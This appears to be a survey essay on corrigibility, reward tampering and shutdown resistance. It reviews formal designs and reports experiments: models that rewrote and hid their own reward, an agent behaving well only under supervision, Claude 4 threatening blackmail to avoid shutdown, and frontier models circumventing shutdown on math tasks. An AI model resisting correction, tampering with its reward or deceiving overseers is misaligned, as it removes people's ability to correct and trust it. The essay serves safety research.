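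Giving the human more information does not always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control.

Letting the assistant tell the human everything it knows solves the problem. Letting it tell her only part may not, and can even make the assistant wait less often. Someone deciding whether to take the paper off the lens should therefore want a full account of what the agent knows about the paper, because a summary might not give the agent a reason to wait for her decision.

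An assistant that bypasses people only when this benefits them may still be a concern. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what people care about, possibly including having the final say.

### When an assistance agent does shut down as wanted

These failures raise the question of what has to be true for an assistance agent to stop when it should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, answer it for a single decision about shutdown. They call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would leave the human worse off, judged by what she can observe. They prove that an assistance agent meets this standard under four conditions:

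1. By the time it decides, its observations have told it what the human values.
2. Its decision settles whether it actually shuts down.
3. The human does not ask for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from her values, the agent knows everything that she knows.

Each condition excludes a problem from the earlier examples. Carey's faulty agent fails the first because it misreads what the human values. An agent that has handed its work to other programs may fail the second, since those programs could keep running after it stops. A human who sometimes blocks good actions violates the third, and one who has private information, such as her version of the operating system, may violate the fourth.

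An agent could meet this standard and still ignore what people tell it, as long as it worked out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore also define a standard based on instructions. The agent must obey a request to shut down, make sure that the human is in a position to ask whenever she should, and not make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do harm. They prove that a shutdown-aligned agent meets a slightly weaker version of this if four things hold:

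1. It does not simply shut down in every case.
2. Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
3. Whenever the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when she should, the agent allows that shutdown might be best.
4. Switching it off would not do harm on average.

This version is weaker because the agent has to obey only the requests that actually arise. It might still disobey a request it never expected to receive.

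The third item in the second list is the uncertainty that an assistance agent is supposed to have. It contributes to the proof only together with the other conditions. Carey and Everitt say that those conditions hold only in restricted circumstances, and they consider only shutdown. For restoration, the second condition would have to be that the agent's decision determines whether the signal becomes accurate again, which is harder to guarantee when the agent has changed several parts of the system.

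### Tampering with evidence about human choices

All these arguments assume that the agent sees people's choices directly, but in practice it sees only what a camera, a keyboard or a log file passes on. Cohen and colleagues argue that an assistance agent may therefore have the same reason to tamper as an agent trained on reward. It would seize the channel through which it observes human choices, rather than a reward signal.

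The argument again involves two hypotheses about the agent's objective. It is either whatever the human's choices reveal about her (the person hypothesis) or whatever the recorded choices reveal (the record hypothesis). The two agree as long as the record is accurate. But an agent that accepts the record hypothesis can make its objective easy to satisfy by writing its own record, and it then has a reason to stop anyone from restoring an accurate one.

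The figures are the same as when the agent hid the sheet of paper from the human in the restoration game. Reading her true choice is worth 8 on either hypothesis. Forging a record of her approving the paper is worth only 4 on the person hypothesis, in line with Russell's answer to wireheading, but 10 on the record hypothesis. If the agent gives the record hypothesis probability c, forging is worth 4 + 6c, which is more than 8 when c is above two thirds.

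The disagreement is therefore about c and how the agent arrives at it. A reward-trained agent can test the two hypotheses by holding up a sheet of paper and looking at its next reward. An assistance agent has no obvious equivalent test, because it never observes its own payoff, and a forged record shows what the agent wrote under either hypothesis. Experience may therefore move c little from the value that design and training gave it. If the designers can define the agent's objective as the person's own preferences, with the record as fallible evidence of them, c is zero and Russell is right. If the agent has to learn its objective from data, the data fit both hypotheses, and the argument of Cohen and colleagues applies.

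Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can yet give the right objective to a system that learns its own model of the world. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, he says that programmers can reward such a system for what a webcam shows but don't know how to give it a goal about the objects themselves. Russell answers that not every AI system is of this kind. AlphaZero, for instance, is partly an old-fashioned search program whose goal people wrote down, and future systems might also combine learning with parts that people can program. Neither offers a working example of an agent with the right objective in an open-ended setting, so whether one can be built remains an open question.

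Even an agent with the right objective may interfere with the evidence a human sees. Garber and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others in which assistance agents do this. They find similar behavior in their own model when the human does not consider why the assistant is asking her. Extra information can then lead her to worse decisions, so the assistant may prefer her to have less.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent tampers with what the human tells it. The human has one of three preferences, and the agent has to choose the matching action. It can first manipulate her, which it believes will shift her report by one place, so that she names the second option when she wants the first. The agent manipulates her and then corrects for the shift, because it expects this to be worth more than the 2/3 it would get by leaving her alone. If she reports her preference accurately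 despite the manipulation, the correction makes the agent choose the wrong action, and the result is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she says gets 2/3 in both cases.

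## Designs meant to make an agent accept correction whatever its goal

An assistance agent accepts correction only while it has the right doubts about its goal and expects people to choose well. Other researchers look for designs that would make an agent accept correction even if its goal were wrong and it had no doubts about that goal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) presents one such design as a "third line of defence", in case training produces an agent that neither shares human aims nor reliably dislikes resisting shutdown.

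### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that judges every future state by the reward function it has now, not the one it will have then. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

Suppose the agent's reward function returns the number the camera reads, which is 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.99. A standard agent that rewrites the function to return 1 every time expects a total of 100. An agent that evaluates the future with its present reward function still counts camera readings, so it expects no more than 60 after the rewrite. It expects 60 without the rewrite too, so it has no reason to make the change.

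Such an agent may still care what happens to its reward function, because the function will steer its later actions. Its response depends on how it plans. A change-aware agent expects a new function to make it pursue something else, which scores worse under its present function, so it protects that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the function rewards rocks by mistake, this agent avoids both the tiles that change the parameters and the user who would correct the mistake, and then collects rocks. It is incorrigible even though it has no incentive to tamper for a higher reward.

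A change-blind agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, although it will actually follow whatever function it has at each step. It expects to gain or lose nothing from a new function, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. The user corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on the designers' priorities, because an agent that lets people change its function also won't protect that function from accidental changes.

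Their proofs also require the function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the function, even a change-blind agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The change-blind design covers restoration when the function itself was tampered with, but not when a sheet of paper was put over the camera lens. Cohen objects that the agent can still tamper with the function's inputs in this way. The sheet raises every later camera reading to 1, which the agent's present function scores at 100. Removing the sheet would lower the agent's score by 40, so both kinds of agent have reason to prevent its removal.

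With a change-blind agent, people may be able to get around this by leaving the paper where it is and rewriting the function so that it gives reward only while the lens is clear. The agent has no reason to resist the rewrite, and afterwards it has reason to take the paper down itself. However, an agent that locks the room to protect the paper may also keep people from reaching the computer that holds the function.

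Everitt and colleagues also analyse Bill Hibbard's proposal to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world as input, in place of the camera image. An agent that has put up the paper knows that the box still shows 0.6, so its reward stays at 0.6. The difficulty shifts to the people who write the function, who must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent must also have learned to represent the number on the box, which it will do only if its observations sometimes reveal that number. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that combines this design with change-blind planning has no reason for either kind of tampering. They leave turning the design into a practical algorithm to later work.

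### Paying an agent for being corrected

Indifference methods adjust an agent's reward so that the agent neither gains nor loses from some event, such as a correction. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several that designers could add to a reward they do not fully understand.

Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and a human rechecks 1 per cent of them. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that plans for both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because it then expects a reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gave wristbands only to people who look old enough.

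To prevent this, the designers make a payment to the robot when it moves from the door to the bar:

payment = (the most it could still have earned under the old reward) − (what it expects to earn under the new one)

The compensatory reward cancels whatever the robot gains at the bar from its extra wristbands, so its best strategy at the door is to judge people's ages as accurately as it can. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards.

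The method works for any change of reward function, so in principle it covers restoring a tampered one. In the paper's example, restoration lowers the agent's total reward from 100 to 60, and the method adds 40 so that the agent ends up with 100 either way. But the extra reward has to reach the agent somehow. A camera whose reading cannot go above 1 cannot deliver 40, and an agent that has seized one signal may also seize any second signal used to deliver it. The designers would therefore have to build the extra reward into the agent's objective before the agent gains that much control.

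Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the payment rule is also unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. If the designers subtract 99 per cent of the 60, the payment is 40.6 and the agent has a small reason to keep the rule. But the agent also gains 0.6 from being restored, so it has a small reason to cause a restoration if it can.

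Another of their methods makes an agent act as if an event could never happen. The designers give the agent a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so its actions in that case cannot change its reward. An agent that acted as if nobody would ever remove the paper would have no reason to guard it. But the proof holds only if the agent cannot influence the event's probability, and the agent in the example can influence whether people reach the camera.

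Carey shows how little it takes to undo a payment for shutdown. In the game with the sign error, the faulty agent takes a detour around the place where people can tell it to stop. Carey tries two kinds of payment to prevent this, a large fixed one and one equal to what the agent would expect if it carried on:

| Payment for shutting down | Effect of the detour on the agent's reward | What happens | Value to the human |
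|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fixed | Makes no difference here | Working and faulty agents both shut down | 0 |
| What it would expect if it carried on from the button | Slight loss | People can stop the faulty agent | 0.9 |
| What it would expect if it carried on from the button | Slight gain | The faulty agent takes the detour | Below 0 |

Carey considers a slight gain as realistic as a slight loss, because the agent might find another use for the parts of the shutdown button. The same applies to the paper. Once the agent expects a compensating reward of 40 for restoration, blocking people and standing aside are both worth 100. The agent will therefore block people if doing so gains it an extra 0.1.

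Designers could instead keep raising the compensation to match whatever the agent would get by avoiding the button. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, and its objective would not determine what it does. Designers could tell it to let people decide in such cases, but then it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which removes much of the point of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

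Even if the compensating reward worked perfectly, it would only make the agent indifferent to correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limit and hope later research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

### Learning methods that ignore overrides

How an agent learns can also determine whether it plans around human intervention. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action a supervisor may replace with another. They compare four learning algorithms:

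- Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action at the next step. Overrides do not enter the estimate, so the agent learns as if nobody would override it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent itself would choose next, so it ignores overrides too.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, including any override. The agent learns to avoid situations in which people will override it.
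- An evolution strategy tries out whole patterns of behaviour and keeps those that earn the most, however they do it.

In a small grid with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it.

In a further test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before a real task, the supervisor simulates the agent. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

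| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour for real | Reward from its chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

The algorithms learned these behaviours in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt say the two algorithms that earned the least are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

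But an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores other interference with its actions. In another grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, which makes many of its later moves random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

An override changes the agent's actions, whereas restoration changes its reward signal. Suppose a supervisor takes control of the agent's arm and uses it to pull the paper off the lens. A Q-learning agent would not learn to avoid the supervisor, but it would still have learned that a covered lens brings more reward, so it would put the paper back as soon as it controlled its arm again.

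### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets out a procedure that turns almost any goal into a version that accepts updates. An update here is a change of goal or a shutdown that people send through an approved channel. The original goal must not value preventing updates for its own sake. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designers make the agent short-sighted. Each action earns an immediate reward equal to the total that the original goal predicts from it, and the agent cares about nothing later. This alone does not help, because the prediction still includes whatever the agent would gain by blocking updates.
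2. They let the agent refuse updates at no cost, as part of choosing an action. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them.
3. They reward every action as if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it did. Refusing and accepting are now worth the same to it.
4. They add a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent's reward function contains a mistake. By the agent's own standard, keeping the function is worth 100 and having it repaired is worth 60. If the agent accepts updates, there is a 50% chance that people will repair the function. The agent loses 1 if it blocks the update channel, and the bonus is 0.5.

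| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel alone and refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the channel alone and accept updates | 80 | 100.5 |
| Block the channel and refuse updates | 99 | 99 |
| Block the channel and accept updates | 99 | 99.5 |

With its original goal, the agent refuses the repair, and it would block the channel if it could not refuse. Its best choice under the transformed goal is to leave the channel alone and accept the repair. It also has no reason to provoke a repair, because it receives the bonus whether or not one arrives. This is an advantage over the indifference payment of 40.6.

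Carey's trivial gain is still a problem. If blocking the channel gains the agent 1 for some unrelated reason, blocking and accepting is worth 101.5 and becomes the best option. Hudson notes that the people who build the channel must ensure that disrupting it leaves the agent worse off. By Hudson's definition, this agent would still be corrigible, because it would have done the same if updates were impossible, but the people trying to repair it would be unable to use the channel.

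Hudson extends the result to one kind of reward tampering. An agent might come to value the rewards themselves and rewrite its goal to make high rewards easier to get. The designers can prevent this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. Rewriting the goal then can't raise that reward, because it has already been given, and the agent does not care about later ones. The same timing also removes the agent's reason to tamper with its own beliefs so that it predicts a larger total reward.

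If the original goal is to maximize the camera's number, putting the paper on the lens still has a predicted value of 100. The transformed agent therefore puts it up, because the transformation preserves the choices the agent would make under its original goal. The theorem does not cover taking the paper down, which changes the agent's surroundings and not its goal. As with the change-blind agent, someone who wants to remove the paper would do better to send the agent a new goal first.

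Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time unless the agent has first pressed a button to disable it, and only one tile counts as an approved channel. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs when both tiles were active and in 92 per cent when only the approved one was, both close to the rate at which a tile sends the signal. A standard agent and agents with a small or large bonus for shutting down each accepted in less than 10 per cent of runs. An agent with no power to refuse disabled the approved tile in about 80 per cent of runs when only that tile was active, much as Carey's faulty agent takes the detour.

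The other experiment is closer to restoration, because an agent keeps running after the update. The agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the change 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a standard agent. A large bonus for accepting did almost as well there, at 96 per cent, but did worse where fruit was scarcer. The update swaps in behaviour that Hudson had trained separately, so the experiment tests whether the agent resists being replaced without requiring it to learn a corrected goal.

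These are small worlds with a clearly marked channel. Hudson has not yet tried the method on language models and points out that a corrigible agent can still do permanent damage before anyone sends an update.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. An agent lacks a preference, in this sense, if it chooses between two options at random. For example, someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. These preferences can't be represented by giving each flavour a single score. Soares and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent has such scores, so it does not apply to such agents.

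In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but will probably run for longer.

| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

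An ordinary maximizer expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in every column, so it allows shutdown. Resisting would mean giving up a paperclip for a better chance of a longer run, and the agent does not prefer longer runs to shorter ones. To train such agents, Thornley gives them less reward when they repeatedly choose runs of the same length. The method has worked in simple reinforcement learning agents.

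The argument depends on the agent losing something by resisting. It might lose nothing if, for example, the most convenient place to build its factory is on top of the off switch. Thornley proposes installing several switches, since the agent is unlikely to cover them all by accident.

A harder case is an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. It might expect to make 10 paperclips in a two-step run if it resists, but only 3 if it does not. Neither option is then better at both run lengths. The full version of Thornley's proposal has the agent add its utilities across run lengths and ignore how likely each length is. If one paperclip counts as one unit at both lengths, allowing shutdown scores 4 (1 + 3) and resisting scores 10 (0 + 10), so the agent resists.

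Thornley replies that succeeding with almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to resist feebly. In the example, feeble resistance raises the chance of a longer run by only 0.0001. This reply makes the case less worrying, but only if the agent draws that inference and feeble resistance is ineffective.

Thornley claims only that these agents allow shutdown, and sets modification aside. Restoring the reward leaves the agent running, so it need not change the length of the run, and the agent has ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. Over two steps, a reward-seizing agent of this kind gets a total reward of 2 with the paper up and 1.2 with it down, so it has the usual reason to guard the paper.

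People could switch the agent off, take the paper down and start a new agent. The old agent would not give up anything to prevent this, as long as it counts the restart as a separate run. If it sees the restart as a continuation of its own run, it again has reason to protect the paper before it is switched off.

The idea itself might stretch further. Thornley mentions that similar conditions could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain groups of outcomes but not between the groups. For restoration, the groups could be runs in which people restore the signal at the same step. Suppose blocking people loses the agent 0.1:

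| | Total if people restore the signal after one step | Total if they never restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 1.6 | 2 |
| Block | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Standing aside is better in each column, so an agent with no preference between the columns would stand aside. This extension is only an illustration. To train such an agent, designers would need a definition of restoration that it could not misread. It is much easier to tell whether an agent has stopped than whether its reward signal matches what people intended.

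### Agents that aim to be switched off

One design makes being switched off the agent's primary goal, so that this goal gives it no reason to resist shutdown, and makes useful work its secondary goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, 2025) also discusses it. The agent does the work if it is too weak to reach the switch, but if it is capable enough to be dangerous, it reaches the switch and stops. Alternatively, people can promise to switch the agent off once it has done a task well.

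In Conitzer's version, the agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as people can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has an off switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry people should be enough for the agent to get out of the inner sandbox. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, people can set up a web page that shuts the agent down on its first visit.

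Conitzer lists many ways for this to go wrong. The agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. People might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent is dangerous. Or they might come to depend on the agent, which then works out how to leave. An informal proof that people would never create a dangerous agent needs four assumptions:

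1. Some lower level of ability than any dangerous one is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an agent between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That agent switches itself off at once.
4. People then stop building stronger agents.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what designers would have to get right.

A repair that leaves the agent running does not advance its primary goal of being switched off. While it cannot reach the switch, it pursues its secondary goal, and if that is to maximize the camera's number, it guards the paper. The version with a promise might encourage tampering, because if people judge the work by the camera, a false 1 could get the agent switched off sooner. Once it was off, they could repair the signal without opposition. The design can therefore make it safer to repair a signal after shutdown, but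 it gives a running agent no reason to accept the repair.

### What remains after shutdown

Cohen's more general objection to relying on an off switch is that switching off the original agent may not stop what it has started. If the agent has built a machine that keeps people away from the camera, the machine will go on guarding the paper even if the agent stops as soon as anyone asks. Restoring the reward faces the same difficulty, since a helper can put the paper back after people remove it.

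Thornley replies that an agent could get helpers most easily by copying itself, and the copies would also be neutral about when they stop. To get a capable helper without that neutrality, the agent would probably have to train one, which would give it an alignment problem of its own and give people something to watch for. This is a reasonable answer for helpers that are advanced agents, but it does not address a simple machine that locks a door and has no preferences.

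Hudson changes the transformation to cover other agents that the agent creates. The agent can refuse updates on behalf of those agents, and any they create in turn, so it gains nothing by making them hard to update. It also loses reward for creating any agent that lacks this property. Designers need to define what counts as creating an agent, which Hudson leaves to further research. Hudson also expects the mechanism for refusing updates to be difficult to build.

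### The cost of these designs

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that designs for safe shutdown reduce performance too much. The strength of this objection depends on the design.

Thornley's agents can serve their users badly because they ignore the probability of shutdown. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user 1 dollar now or 3 dollars at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down in between. It waits for the 3 dollars, as the user would want. But it would also wait if the chance of shutdown were 99 per cent, when waiting would earn the user only 3 cents on average. Hudson makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that very unlikely events could dominate such an agent's choices.

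Designers could reduce the loss, because Thornley's method lets them choose how much weight the agent gives to runs of each length. If they weighted the shorter run 99 times as heavily, taking the dollar now would score 100 and waiting would score 3. But they would have to set the weights in advance, because an agent that adjusted them to reflect how its own actions affect shutdown would again have a reason to resist.

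The objection is weaker against Hudson's transformation, at least in theory. The transformed agent takes the same actions as the original until an update arrives, and it may do better because it uses no resources to prevent updates. In the tile experiment, it reached its target in every run where the approved tile was inactive. The cost of training a large model this way is still unknown. Conitzer's agents might waste time looking for the off switch, though Conitzer expects that designers could make giving up after a short while the agents' best option.

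How much performance is worth giving up depends on how likely the agent is to need correcting. In Carey's game, the agent without a working off switch is worth at most −0.6, so people would do better not to use it. With a working switch it is worth 0.9, so they should accept any loss of performance smaller than 0.9. Developers who think their agent has no fault would see no benefit that justifies the loss. Conitzer worries that a company might leave out the safeguard even for a small gain in productivity.

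## Whether trained AI systems behave like the agent in the argument

Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that plans for reward, and comes to aim at the number its camera reads, would resist having a tampered reward restored. Developers make a language model by taking a program that has learned to predict text and rewarding some of its outputs and not others. The model's goals are whatever this process produces, since developers do not write them in directly. Whether the argument applies to such systems therefore depends on whether training by reward tends to produce an agent that pursues reward.

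### What reward does to a learner

Some researchers think trained AI systems usually do not behave like the agent in the argument. Common training methods strengthen whatever computation led to a rewarded action, making that computation more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it drops rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot was probably computing something like "there is a can in front of me, so pick it up", and training strengthens that computation. If none of the robot's computation concerned the button, training does not strengthen any concern with the button.

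The robot may later work out what the button does and find a way to reach it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but a robot that cares about collecting rubbish has no reason to want that. It might even avoid the button, because it can foresee that a robot that presses a button all day collects no rubbish. Many people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

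Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents may not want reward itself, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants tidy rooms score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving many descendants, but most people do not make that their aim.

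This is the same ambiguity as the one between the box and the camera. Cohen and colleagues expect a capable planner to run the experiment that separates the two hypotheses and then pursue whatever produces reward. The sceptics expect an agent that already cares about rubbish to have no motive for acting on the result.

The sceptical argument mainly concerns methods that reinforce behaviour directly. It is weaker for an agent built to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because that agent is a reward maximizer by design. Language models are a harder case, because before reinforcement learning they are trained on a great deal of text about reward, including stories about AI systems that chase it. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present when reinforcement learning begins, and it can strengthen them like any others.

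Another reply applies to any versatile agent. Suppose developers drop an agent into a video game it has never seen, let it play 50 times and then move it to another. In each game, the agent can try ten approaches, and only one scores. An agent that tries them in turn and watches its reward finds the right one by the tenth play at the latest, so it scores in at least 41 of the 50 plays. An agent that picks one approach and ignores reward scores in 5 on average. To do well across many such games, an agent has to work out where reward comes from and then deliberately pursue it. An agent that learns this strategy in games may also use it elsewhere.

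This seems right about what a versatile agent must be able to do, but it leaves open what the agent will want to do with that ability. A monk can correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still not take it. Similarly, an agent could know exactly how its reward arises without wanting to put a sheet of paper over the lens. However, the agent's deeper motive may matter less than the sceptics suggest. An agent that pursues its score only because it likes winning would still guard a score it had seized, as long as it counts that score as winning.

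The two views differ on what an agent would do if it had to choose between finishing its task and getting the reward. A reward maximizer would reliably take the reward.

### Guarding the button to protect other goals

An agent that does not value reward might still seek control of the reward button, because whoever controls it can change the agent's later goals. The change-aware agent that Everitt and colleagues describe protects its reward function for a similar reason.

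During training, this could give an agent a reason to keep the paper over the lens. Many learning methods strengthen an action only to the extent that its reward exceeds the average. With the paper up, every action earns 1, so no reward exceeds the average and the agent's goals stop changing. Taking the paper down restarts the training. Suppose the tidying robot expects to put away 100 pieces of rubbish if its goals stay as they are, but only 60 if renewed training teaches it to leave some pieces alone. With an even chance of restoration, it expects to put away 80, so preventing restoration gains it 20 pieces. The reward-seizing agent in the earlier example also gained 20, but this robot has no interest in the camera's number.

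People could persuade this robot to let them take the paper down by promising to stop training, because it would lose nothing if it believed them. That promise would not work on a reward-seizing agent. This robot would also resist a correction that changed its goals, even if the correction raised its reward from the 0.8 written on the paper to an average of 0.9. A reward-seizing agent would welcome that change.

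Developers usually stop updating a language model's parameters before they release it, and the model receives no reward in ordinary use. Under these conditions, an agent that wants to protect its goals has little reason to care whether a score is accurate, unless it expects developers to train it later on a record of its actions.

### Goals that count against resisting

An agent can have an incentive to resist and still not act on it. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many final goals, and that an action that serves one may not serve them as a whole. Self-preservation helps with most tasks, but an agent that also values respecting human preferences may do better overall by letting people switch it off.

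Whether an agent resists having its reward restored depends on whether it gains more from blocking people than it counts as lost by overriding them. If blocking them gains it 20 in reward, it stands aside if it counts overriding them as a loss of 30, but blocks them if it counts the loss as only 10. The argument of Cohen and colleagues does not establish how large the agent counts this loss to be, and neither does the hope that training has made the agent considerate.

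Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Suppose an agent gets 100 if the paper stays up and nobody asks about it, 60 if someone asks and it complies, and 50 if someone asks and it refuses. This agent takes the paper down when asked. But it does best if nobody asks, so it has a reason to keep people from finding out about the paper. It would tolerate correction but might still deceive people, unless it also cared about how it had avoided the request.

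Another of Thorstad's points applies less to reward tampering. Arguments about existential catastrophe depend on agents that resist shutdown even when their actions would be catastrophic, but a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. Keeping a false score on a piece of software would not defeat those goals, so they may do little to stop an agent from resisting a correction to the score.

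### Models that rewrote their own reward

How much weight current AI systems give to these goals has to be determined by experiment. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment, tested whether a language model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. Researchers trained the model in a series of settings, each offering a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final setting, which they used only for testing, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward.

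The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent), and in 7 of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, we would expect about 137 attempts in that many trials, so chance is a very unlikely explanation of the difference.

Training against the early sycophancy made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary training for harmlessness made no significant difference. The researchers had told the model that it was in training, given it a private space for planning, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty, so Anthropic drew no conclusion about how the models of the time would behave in realistic use.

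The experiment shows that training a model on lesser forms of cheating can lead it to tamper with its reward. It is poor evidence that the model is a reward maximizer, which should have taken a clear opportunity for more reward nearly every time it understood one. This model left its reward alone in more than 99.8 per cent of trials. The 7 cover-ups are the closest it came to resisting correction, since people cannot restore a reward if they do not know it has been tampered with. But nobody tried to restore the original code, so the results do not show how the model would have responded.

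In another experiment, researchers had models generate 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm a cheat would do and in whether anyone was overseeing the work. Each task's instructions stated how the reward would be calculated. Human checkers judged that 88 per cent of the tasks that allowed cheating worked as intended. After further training on cheats that did minor harm, a model also cheated successfully much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. This is evidence that a willingness to cheat carries over to more harmful tasks, but the experiment did not test whether a model would also obstruct a repair to its reward.

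If bad habits spread in this way, removing the small ones should also help with the large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but the sycophancy result suggests that removing small bad habits may not fully eliminate the large ones.

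### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Researchers have studied shutdown more than restoration. In a test of Claude 4 that Thorstad describes, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad regards an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive assessment. They gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

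Those rates come from a version in which nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. Adding instructions changed the results a great deal:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Treat it as more important than any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad gives figures only for Grok 4 in the last two rows.

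Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a similar set-up to investigate why models resist shutdown, but applied a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Under the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the team told the model that a shutdown might come and that it should allow the shutdown, and to 100 per cent when they also made clear that allowing it took priority over the task. The clearer wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, even when the models learned that a newer system would replace them.

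In another version, the team kept the original wording but asked for shutdown only after the model had finished its task, and Gemini complied every time. If it had been trying to stay switched on for its own sake, finishing the task should not have made such a difference. Its written reasoning also suggested that the task was the motive, because in the other runs where it failed to comply, it was looking for a way to finish its work or save its progress.

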